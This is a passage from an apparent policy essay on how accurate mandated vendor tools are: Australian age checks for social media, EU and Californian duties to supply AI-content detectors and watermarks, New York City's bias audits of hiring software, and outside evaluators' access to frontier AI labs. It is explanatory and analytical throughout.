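An accuracy limit should apply to a person's final result, not to each scan. For example, a rule could require that no more than a stated share of 15-year-olds manage to keep an account within 30 days, using as many attempts as the platform permits. Testers can measure this by recruiting teenagers to try.

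Banning retries would penalise people with bad lighting or a cracked camera, and eSafety accepts that some allowance is necessary. Changing the method is more useful. In another eSafety example, Jo, who is 15, passes a face scan as 16 or over. Jo's father later reports the account, and the platform agrees there is reason for suspicion but lets Jo choose another face scan, which Jo also passes. eSafety advises platforms that have reason to suspect a user to move to a stronger check, such as one based on a bank account or identity document. This also fixes the buffer's weakness, because it gives a second check to children who have already fooled the first.

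### What happened next in Australia

A larger study found a smaller effect than the parents' survey had. In July 2026 eSafety published the first findings from a two-year evaluation that follows more than 4,000 children and families. By March, the share of under-16s with a social media account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who used social media, with or without an account, had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of those who had accounts before the rule had kept them or made new ones, and the main reason given was again that platforms had failed to put effective age checks in place.

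The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, later described the result as a 20% decrease in account holding, according to MLex (2026). That is correct as a relative change (10.3 points out of 52.4). The parents' survey implies a fall of 37%. The two studies have different samples, but children also have accounts their parents don't know about, and the evaluation found that parents' awareness had declined for some groups, especially girls and children aged 10 to 12. A regulator that judges an age rule by asking parents may therefore overestimate its effect.

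Some figures in the press make the rule look less effective than it is. ABC News cites a British Medical Journal study in which 85% of a group of Australian 12- to 17-year-olds still used restricted platforms. That group includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who are allowed accounts, and the law doesn't stop younger children from watching videos without one.

eSafety had hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of its five investigations by the middle of 2026. In July it said that its concerns about the five platforms remained and promised a second compliance update "in the coming weeks". In August Inman Grant said that enforcement action was likely. On 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, named Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube as the services that eSafety intended to take to the Federal Court. Nobody had filed a case at that point, more than ten months after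 the duty began. Until a court rules, no platform can be sure how accurate its checks need to be.

Parliament has meanwhile considered tougher powers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the government wanted eSafety to be able to demand information from age-check vendors as well as platforms, so that it could test platforms' accounts of how children get past the checks. Wells said in October that the commissioner now had more powers and was using them to prepare the case. Access to vendors' information probably matters more for an accuracy duty than the size of the fine, because vendors may hold the pass rates and retry counts that a regulator needs.

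Published figures for the maximum fine differ, partly because the law sets it in penalty units. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the original maximum of A$49.5 million is 30,000 units and that the government proposed 60,000 units, or A$99 million, for systematic breaches. Both amounts include the usual fivefold multiplier for companies but use an old value for the unit. The unit rose to A$364 on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), which makes 60,000 units worth A$109.2 million for a company (60,000 × 5 × 364). ABC News still gave the maximum as A$49.5 million in November.

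### Whether to require a tool before anyone has proved it

Australia legislated before it tested age checks. Its Act received royal assent on 10 December 2024, according to the Australian Government's register, and the age-check trial published its results the following year. The case for legislating first is that children are being harmed now, and more would be harmed during a delay. A mandate also creates paying customers, which gives vendors a reason to improve their software. The number of programs in NIST's evaluation grew from six to 33 in 15 months while several governments were adopting age rules, and the best results improved. That fits the argument, although the software might have improved as quickly without any mandate.

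Stronger support comes from what eSafety learned after the rule took effect. Laboratory tests would not have revealed that platforms allowed ten attempts at an age check or failed to ask for one. But there is still no evidence that children are better off. eSafety saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts in January and February 2026, compared with a year earlier. It reasonably considers three months too early to judge, but the claim that delay would have seriously harmed children is also unproven so far.

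People who want validation first argue that a mandate turns the public into test subjects, and that a government that has staked its reputation on a tool will be slow to admit the tool's faults. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, recall that many in their field warned about age checks before the Act passed. They also think higher penalties can achieve only so much. The trial's figures for 15-year-olds support them on accuracy, and were available before the duty began, in time for the government to require a buffer. But validation would not have helped with children whom platforms never asked to prove their age.

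Validation can also go on indefinitely. In 2021 the US Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, to require technology in new cars that detects drunk or impaired drivers and stops or limits the car. It has to work passively, so drivers wouldn't have to blow into a breathalyzer. The statute requires the technology to detect impairment "accurately" but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and it gave the agency until November 2024 to write a workable standard. The agency asked for evidence in January 2024 but missed the deadline. It still had no final rule at the start of 2026, and that January the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to defund the mandate.

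The agency has a good reason to hesitate. Someone who drives to work and back and runs a few errands may start a car 1,000 times a year. If the system wrongly stops a sober driver once in 1,000 starts, that driver gets locked out about once a year. This false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be excellent for an age check but is far too high for a car. Waiting also puts lives at risk, since drunk-driving crashes kill more than 10,000 people a year in the United States.

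The two cases differ in how easily someone can undo a mistake. A 17-year-old whom a face scan wrongly blocks can show a passport the next day. A sober driver whose car won't start at night on an empty road may be in danger, and an appeal won't help. Requiring an imperfect age check is defensible if people can get its errors corrected quickly and platforms have to hand over their results. Requiring an unproven device that can immobilise a car is not defensible, and Congress was right to require a standard first, even though the agency has been slow to write one.

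Privacy and speech objections to age checks don't depend on the tools' error rates. To find users under 16, a platform may have to check adults too, who must then show their face or a document before they can speak or read. Some platforms logged out every Australian account holder and required an outside age check before letting them back in. eSafety lists this as good practice for platforms without a trustworthy model of users' ages. Two challenges to the law are before the High Court. Both raise political speech, and one also raises privacy.

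Designs like Snap's, in which the platform receives only a yes or a no, reduce how much data is shared, but they don't help an adult who objects to being checked at all. That objection gets stronger as the accuracy duty gets stricter, because wider buffers and stronger second checks require more people to show identity documents. Whoever sets the error limit also decides how many adults have to identify themselves, and should publish estimates of both the error rate and the number of adults affected.

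The remaining option is to regulate the harm itself and rely on age as little as possible. A platform that is safer by design also protects the 14-year-olds who get past the age check and the 16-year-olds whom the age rule doesn't cover. Australia took a large step in this direction on 25 November 2026, when Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the Act requires technology companies to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. The Act covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media.

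The new law has no track record yet, and its critics have a point about its wording. The US ambassador, David Brat, objected to its "vaguely defined" harms and predicted that platforms would censor lawful speech to stay safe. A duty to prevent harm is at least as hard to measure as a duty to take reasonable steps. It also doesn't entirely remove the need for age checks. A company that wants to turn off a risky feature for children but keep it for adults still has to work out which users are children, and it will probably buy the same face scans to do so.

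## Requiring AI companies to supply detectors

Age-check rules leave each platform to find a vendor tool for its own use. Since 2 August 2026, the EU and California have also required companies that offer generative AI to supply tools that let anyone check whether a picture or recording came from the company's system. The company that makes the content therefore provides the detector, sets its threshold and, so far, does most of the testing.

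### What the two laws say about accuracy

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowances for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the article's wording.

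Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Most AI products in use in August therefore had four more months. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define the four adjectives without giving any numbers. Reliability means telling a system's output from other content in "nominal conditions", and robustness means still doing so after ordinary alterations or deliberate attacks. But under the guidelines, a company that marks its output without offering a means of detection does not comply, and technical feasibility doesn't depend on one company's resources or skill. A covering note from the European Commission (2026) explains that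 the guidelines apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in all languages.

The Act also requires that people receive this information by the time they are first exposed to the content. Under the guidelines, first exposure is the moment when someone decides to check a file and opens the detector. Someone who watches a fake video without suspecting anything therefore gets no warning under this duty, though a separate duty requires whoever publishes a deepfake to label it.

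California requires companies to supply a detector if their generative AI system has more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025). Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, the tool must be free and let a user "assess whether image, video, or audio content" was created or altered by the company's system. It must also accept uploads or links and be usable from other software. An early version of the bill also covered text, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final law doesn't.

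The closest thing to an accuracy standard in the section on detectors is a clause on feedback. Companies must collect users' comments on the tool's "efficacy" and use the relevant ones in "any attempt" to improve it, but they don't have to try to improve it. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* has stronger wording on marks. It requires companies to offer users a visible label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible, and to include a hidden mark.

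Neither the California law nor the EU law sets a maximum rate of misses or false alarms, specifies what material detectors must be tested on, or lists the edits that a mark must survive. A tool that recognises an unaltered download but fails on every screenshot might satisfy California's detector section. In the EU, the same tool would raise a question about robustness, but the company could answer that nothing better was feasible.

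### How the detectors work

The simplest signal is a signed note in the file's metadata. When an AI system exports an image, software writes a note that AI made it and computes a hash, a short code that changes if the note or the image changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key. A detector uses the matching public key to confirm that the company issued the note and that nobody has altered the file since. Forging a note without the secret key is practically impossible, so false alarms should be very rare. Detectors often miss AI images, though, because a screenshot is a new file without the note, and many programs drop the note when they save a copy.

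A watermark changes the content itself. In an image, software shifts many pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. The detector measures how closely the pixels match the pattern and compares the result with a threshold. An audio watermark does the same with the sound wave.

In text, the watermark has to go into the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would fit. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two random halves before each token, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. A detector with the key can then count how many tokens, *G*, came from the favoured half. In a human text of *T* tokens, about half would do so by chance, so the score is

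*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

where √*T*/2 is the standard deviation. Suppose the detector flags any text in which at least 62.5% of tokens are favoured ones. For 200 tokens, that is a *z* of 3.5, which a human text would reach by chance about once in 4,000 times. For 50 tokens it is only 1.8, and about one human text in 30 would be a false alarm. Short texts are hard to watermark for this reason, and the EU's code exempts those under 200 tokens. Text that allows little choice of words, such as a list of capital cities, is hard to watermark at any length.

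A company can also store a fingerprint of each image its AI tool produces, a compact description that barely changes when somebody compresses or resizes the image. For text, it can store the words themselves. The detector then searches these records for a close match, so the file doesn't need to carry a mark. But the records may contain private material, and a detector that accepts loose matches can wrongly flag a human original. If somebody uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a holiday photo, the original photo may match the fingerprint of the edited one.

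| Change | Signed metadata | Watermark | Stored fingerprint or log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | The signature no longer matches, unless the editing program adds its own | Usually survives a small crop, but weakens as more is cut | Usually survives a small crop, but may fail after a large one |
| Re-saving or screenshot | Often lost on re-saving, and always lost in a screenshot | Usually survives, but weakens with heavy compression | Usually survives |
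| Rewriting text | Lost once somebody copies the text out of the document | Fades as more words change | Only unchanged passages still match |

### Why each tool recognises only its own maker's output

Any program can read signed metadata in a common format, but checking a watermark normally requires the maker's key, and checking a fingerprint requires access to the maker's store of fingerprints. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open AI model, each marking the output with its own key. Someone who found a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors.

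When one of these tools finds nothing, the file may still have come from another company's AI system or have lost its mark. Because the laws require companies to offer a detector, people could easily assume that a negative result means a human made the file.

Trying every detector causes a different problem. If each of the hundred raises a false alarm on one genuine file in 1,000, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a genuine photograph is

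1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To keep the combined rate below 1%, each detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000.

The EU's code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way of passing queries between detectors, build a shared detector, add a signpost (an openly readable mark that identifies which detector to use), or propose something comparable. A signpost has an advantage over the first two options because the user runs only one detector, which avoids most of the accumulated false alarms, but it fails if somebody removes the mark.

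### What the code of practice requires

The European Commission says that it and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, though under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and national authorities will assess them case by case. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

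Signatories must generally put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and text in document files. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Fingerprints and logs are optional and aren't enough on their own. The detector must be free, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run. It must also show whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, which matters because a verified signature is much stronger evidence than a borderline watermark score.

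The code requires signatories to demonstrate "low error rates" but sets no maximum. They must test their own marked output alongside other content, vary the length and subject, and as far as possible use data that was not used to develop the system. The code lists edits that marks should withstand, including compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and then scanning, but it doesn't specify how severe those edits can be or how often the marks must survive them.

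The glossary makes this even vaguer. It defines "error rate" as the chance of misclassifying content as AI-generated, which covers only false alarms, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. The drafters can't have intended this, since the code separately requires accuracy in finding marks, but a company could take advantage of the definition when choosing which figure to report.

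Signatories test their tools against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to, and the code doesn't require them to publish the results. The public is therefore no better able to judge the tools' accuracy than Workado's customers were, although EU regulators can ask for documentation and access to the tools.

### Text is the hardest case

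The Commission ordered a study of text marking while the independent experts were drafting the code. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) compared watermarks, metadata, logs, marks built into a model's weights, and classifiers that need no mark. None of the five met all the legal requirements.

The main trade-off is between marks that are hard to remove and marks that are hard to misuse. A robust watermark survives substantial editing, so someone can turn a chatbot's text into a threat or a lie that still carries the company's mark. Digitally signed metadata prevents this, because any change breaks the signature, but it is easy to delete. Using both helps only partly, since a forger can remove the metadata and then edit the watermarked text. A positive watermark result therefore shows that some of the wording probably came from the company's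 model, but not that the model wrote the text in its current form.

Puccetti nonetheless concluded that current techniques are effective, robust and reliable, with a few remaining weaknesses. That is too generous, because the study found that each method failed at least one requirement. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news organisations, was harsher, judging that no existing solution meets all four of the Act's criteria. Puccetti also found that no method could achieve interoperability without agreement between companies and regulators. One proposal was a central verifier, which would first look for authentic metadata and then send the text to each participating company's detector.

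Watermarking also requires deciding what counts as AI-written. The Commission's guidelines exempt grammar correction, light polishing and translation, but not summaries or paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reported that Anthropic's watermark also marks text that Claude only proofread. The mark is technically correct because the words passed through Claude, but a teacher who finds it in a student's own essay may wrongly conclude that Claude wrote the essay. A publisher, however, can run an entirely AI-written article without a visible label if somebody has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

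Anthropic's announcement drew heavy criticism, although Google appeared to be marking Gemini's output in a similar way already, according to Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). There is little support for the complaint that watermarks make AI writing worse. Experts rejected it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), and Puccetti found no significant loss of quality.

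The public still can't do much with these marks. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December that large technology companies were struggling to let people check text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

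The code lets signatories restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because weak results could mislead other people. There is good reason for this, since a student can lose a degree over a false alarm. But the restriction is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which require detection to be available to anyone who might see the content.

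### The first outside test

In August 2026, Indicator, a publication for investigators of online deception, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, looked for the detectors that the two laws require. They chose 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under California's law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, image generators such as Midjourney, and makers of AI avatars and audio. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

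Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. The EU's grace period could explain a missing tool in Europe, but California's requirement had no such delay. Some companies might argue that someone else's metadata reader meets the requirement, and the EU's code allows shared or third-party detectors. That defence looks weaker in California, where the statute requires a company to make available a tool that assesses whether content came from that company's system.

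Of the companies that had a detector, only one could recognise every image from its own generator. This was an easier task than the laws' supporters had in mind, because each company had designed both the mark and the tool that reads it. But counting perfect scores doesn't show how serious the failures were, since a detector that misses one image in 40 and one that misses 39 in 40 both count as failures.

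A detector with a perfect score may also be less accurate than the score suggests. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests. Split equally among six detectors, that would be about 40 each, and a detector with no misses in 40 tests could still have a true miss rate of about 7%. The tests are strong evidence that many companies weren't ready, but weaker evidence of how good the best tool is.

### Detectors that need no mark

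The required tools can't help with a file from a company that ignores the law, or from an open model whose user has switched off the watermark. The only technical option for those files is a forensic detector, which needs no mark. The code makes forensic detection optional because its drafters did not consider the technology mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Companies that offer it may limit the results to verified experts.

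Verfassungsblog objects that malicious users can avoid marks, so a rule that relies on marks works best on people who aren't trying to hide anything. The essay adds that large AI companies know more than anyone about the telltale signs of their own systems' output, so they should help build forensic detectors. It also criticises the code for giving the public open access to image, audio and video detectors, because wide access makes a detector easier to evade. Someone with unlimited use of a detector can keep altering a fake until it passes.

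The drafters have a point about unreliable tools, since a forensic detector that wrongly flags genuine footage of a war crime could do more harm than one that misses a fake. But their ranking of the methods looks out of date for text. The best classifiers now flag almost no human-written prose, while the code warns that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable. The classifier results cover only text, so images and audio need their own tests.

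A better rule would require the largest AI companies to supply forensic detectors to regulators, journalists and researchers, with published error rates for each type of content. Those users could treat a flag as a reason to investigate. India already makes its largest platforms check uploads for unmarked AI content. The EU can require companies to build and test such tools without letting anyone remove a post based on a detector's score alone.

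### How a regulator could test compliance

European regulators can test detectors before there is an agreed benchmark. The code already gives them free and unlimited use of every signatory's tool, and they can make the test material themselves. Staff would generate new files through ordinary accounts, so companies couldn't prepare special samples. They would add genuine photographs, recordings and human-written text, as well as output from other AI companies. They would run every detector on the same mix, keep the files secret, and replace them as new models came out.

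The edits also have to be the same for everyone. "Robust to cropping" means little without saying how much of the picture remains. A regulator could take the types of edit from the code's list, set one or two strengths for each, such as a crop that keeps 70% of the picture, and publish them in advance. The limits below are invented to show the format.

| Test material | What to count | Example limit |
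|---|---|---|
| The company's own output, unaltered | Misses | 1% |
| The same files after each stated edit | Misses, separately for each edit | 10% |
| Human-made content | False alarms | 1 in 10,000 |
| Other companies' AI output | Wrong attributions to this company | 1 in 10,000 |

The limit on false alarms is much stricter than the limit on misses because people will run a file through many detectors. Testing it also takes far more files. To show with 95% confidence that its true false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a detector must check about 30,000 human-made files without a false alarm. For the 1% limit on misses, 1,000 AI-made files are enough if the detector misses no more than four.

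A few counting rules would prevent easy evasion. An error or an "unsure" verdict on the company's own output should count as a miss, and a company with no working detector should be counted as missing everything. Results for metadata and watermarks should appear separately, since a detector that relies entirely on metadata will do very well on the first row and very badly on screenshots. Human writing that AI only proofread needs its own row, because the Act exempts it and flagging it is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

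California could run the same test, since its law requires the tools to accept queries from other software. But the law's detector section sets no accuracy standard, so a bad result would mainly support the argument that the tool doesn't let users assess anything.

In the EU, a shared test would also help define "technically feasible". Companies can still argue that a method costs too much, and the guidelines don't oblige them to use experimental methods. But if one company's detector recognises 99% of its images after a screenshot and a rival's recognises 40%, the rival will have trouble arguing that nothing better was feasible.

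## Requiring audits of AI systems

An audit examines a system against a stated criterion. When a rule requires a company to buy one, the audit is itself a vendor tool. The auditor can pass a biased program (a miss) or fail a fair one (a false alarm). A regulator testing a watermark detector knows which files came from AI because its own staff made them, but someone auditing hiring software has no known correct answers to check against.

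Hardly anyone knows how often auditors pass bad AI systems or fail good ones, because measuring this requires a set of systems already known to be good or bad. No document records whether a hiring program treats women fairly, and two people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether a gap comes from bias or from real differences in qualifications. With the most advanced AI, the auditor may be judging the risk of a disaster that has never happened, so a clean report could mean either that the system is safe or that the audit was poor.

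### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for complying, although a vendor may arrange an audit and let its customers rely on it.

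The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview therefore doesn't need an audit, even if another employer using identical software does.

The city's rules define independence by listing ties that disqualify an auditor. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But auditors don't need the city's approval, and the company under audit may choose and pay its auditor. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported less truthfully when the companies they audited chose and paid them.

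### How the impact ratio works

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and then divides:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a program advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

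New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result except publish it. US federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which generally treats a ratio below 0.8, such as 0.75, as evidence of adverse impact. One of the city's own sample audits gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published such a result could keep using the tool without breaching the audit law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

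That 0.33 comes from only 12 women, and small samples make audits unreliable even when the auditor does everything right. Suppose a program advances 30% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 0.75, and the auditor has records for 100 women and 100 men. If the pass mark is 0.8, the program will wrongly pass about 37% of the time. A program with a true ratio of 0.85 would wrongly fail about as often. With 1,000 people in each group, both error rates drop to about 15%.

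Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, even if the employer only interviews the top 5%. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio is 0.85 at the median and 0.66 among the top 5%, so the tool would look acceptable in the audit but break the four-fifths rule when the employer used it.

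### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and 14 of those had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ elsewhere in the job market.

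The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, some have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, and some may have bought an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

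Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market break that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a clear motive to do so. Fines for violating the law are at most $1,500 a day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

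Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance in small groups.

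Some of these audits could not have detected bias. An employer with too few records may use "test data", and 16% of the reports did. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives every group much the same result regardless of how the real tool behaves. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible because the city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one.

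Missing data was more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme results possible. If *a* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *x* more applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*a* / (*n* + *x*) and (*a* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

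If 30 of 100 women advanced and another 20 applicants are of unknown sex, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 42%. If the men's rate stays at 40%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.04. Under such worst-case assumptions, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8, but the missing people won't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

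### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) and Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

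If the Comptroller's staff were right, the department missed more than 90% of the violations. Published comparisons of two bodies' checks on the same companies are rare. But both bodies were checking whether employers had complied with the law, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bias audits themselves were accurate.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They work for DCI, a consultancy that performs the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. Better reviews would catch employers that post nothing or post an incomplete audit, but they wouldn't help much with employers that interpret the law's definitions so that it doesn't cover them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file every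 audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. That would make it harder to hide a bad result, though the agency would still need the power to ask an employer how it uses its software.

### Who checks the system under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also covers hiring software, but mostly leaves the checking to the company that sells it. Before putting a "high-risk" system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

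| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and most other listed uses | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

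The outside body is usually a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover.

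Those standards were due in 2025 and arrived late. The delay was the main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which had been set to start in August 2026 for hiring software and August 2027 for AI in products. As of late 2026, vendors of hiring software therefore don't yet have to complete assessments, and nobody knows how often providers or notified bodies will make mistakes in them.

New York requires an outside auditor to calculate a few ratios, while the EU requires a much broader examination but lets most vendors do it themselves. A vendor knows its software better than any auditor does, and self-assessment costs less and produces documents that a regulator can demand later. But a vendor that fails its own product can't sell it, so self-assessments are more likely to miss faults than to report false ones. Most missed faults will stay hidden unless the regulator repeats some of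 the assessments.

### Private verifiers and invited assessors

Some people want governments to license private auditors for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to verify that AI developers were managing their risks. An early version would also have given certified developers some legal protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year.

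The case for licensed verifiers is that they can pay for scarce experts and update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute, while the state supervises a handful of verifiers instead of every model. But developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Legal protection makes this worse, because it would weaken the claim of anyone harmed by a model that a verifier wrongly passed. The state could withdraw a bad verifier's licence, but only if it could tell which verifiers were bad.

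Without a law requiring audits, outsiders mostly depend on AI companies to invite them in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, once had so little access that it asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

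METR now has much better access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access to the company. Six of them work there using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

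OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big report from inside Anthropic, showed how much redaction matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked for about eleven weeks, interviewed some fifteen staff and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,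 and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The public knows this only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose such redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. All similar agreements should include that right, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a conclusion had little support or its supporting evidence was removed.

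A committee of the British House of Commons asked for METR's full report on AI research and development at Anthropic. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Byrne has the better argument, because the need to keep secrets from competitors doesn't justify keeping them from every outside checker.

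METR has been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report which argued that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). One critical review doesn't establish METR's error rate, but it is more evidence of willingness to criticise than there is for the New York auditor with no published failures.

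Voluntary access is weak because a company can refuse it. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute for testing. A company that can choose its assessors for each model can avoid the one most likely to find a problem, even if every assessor is honest.

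### How to measure an auditor

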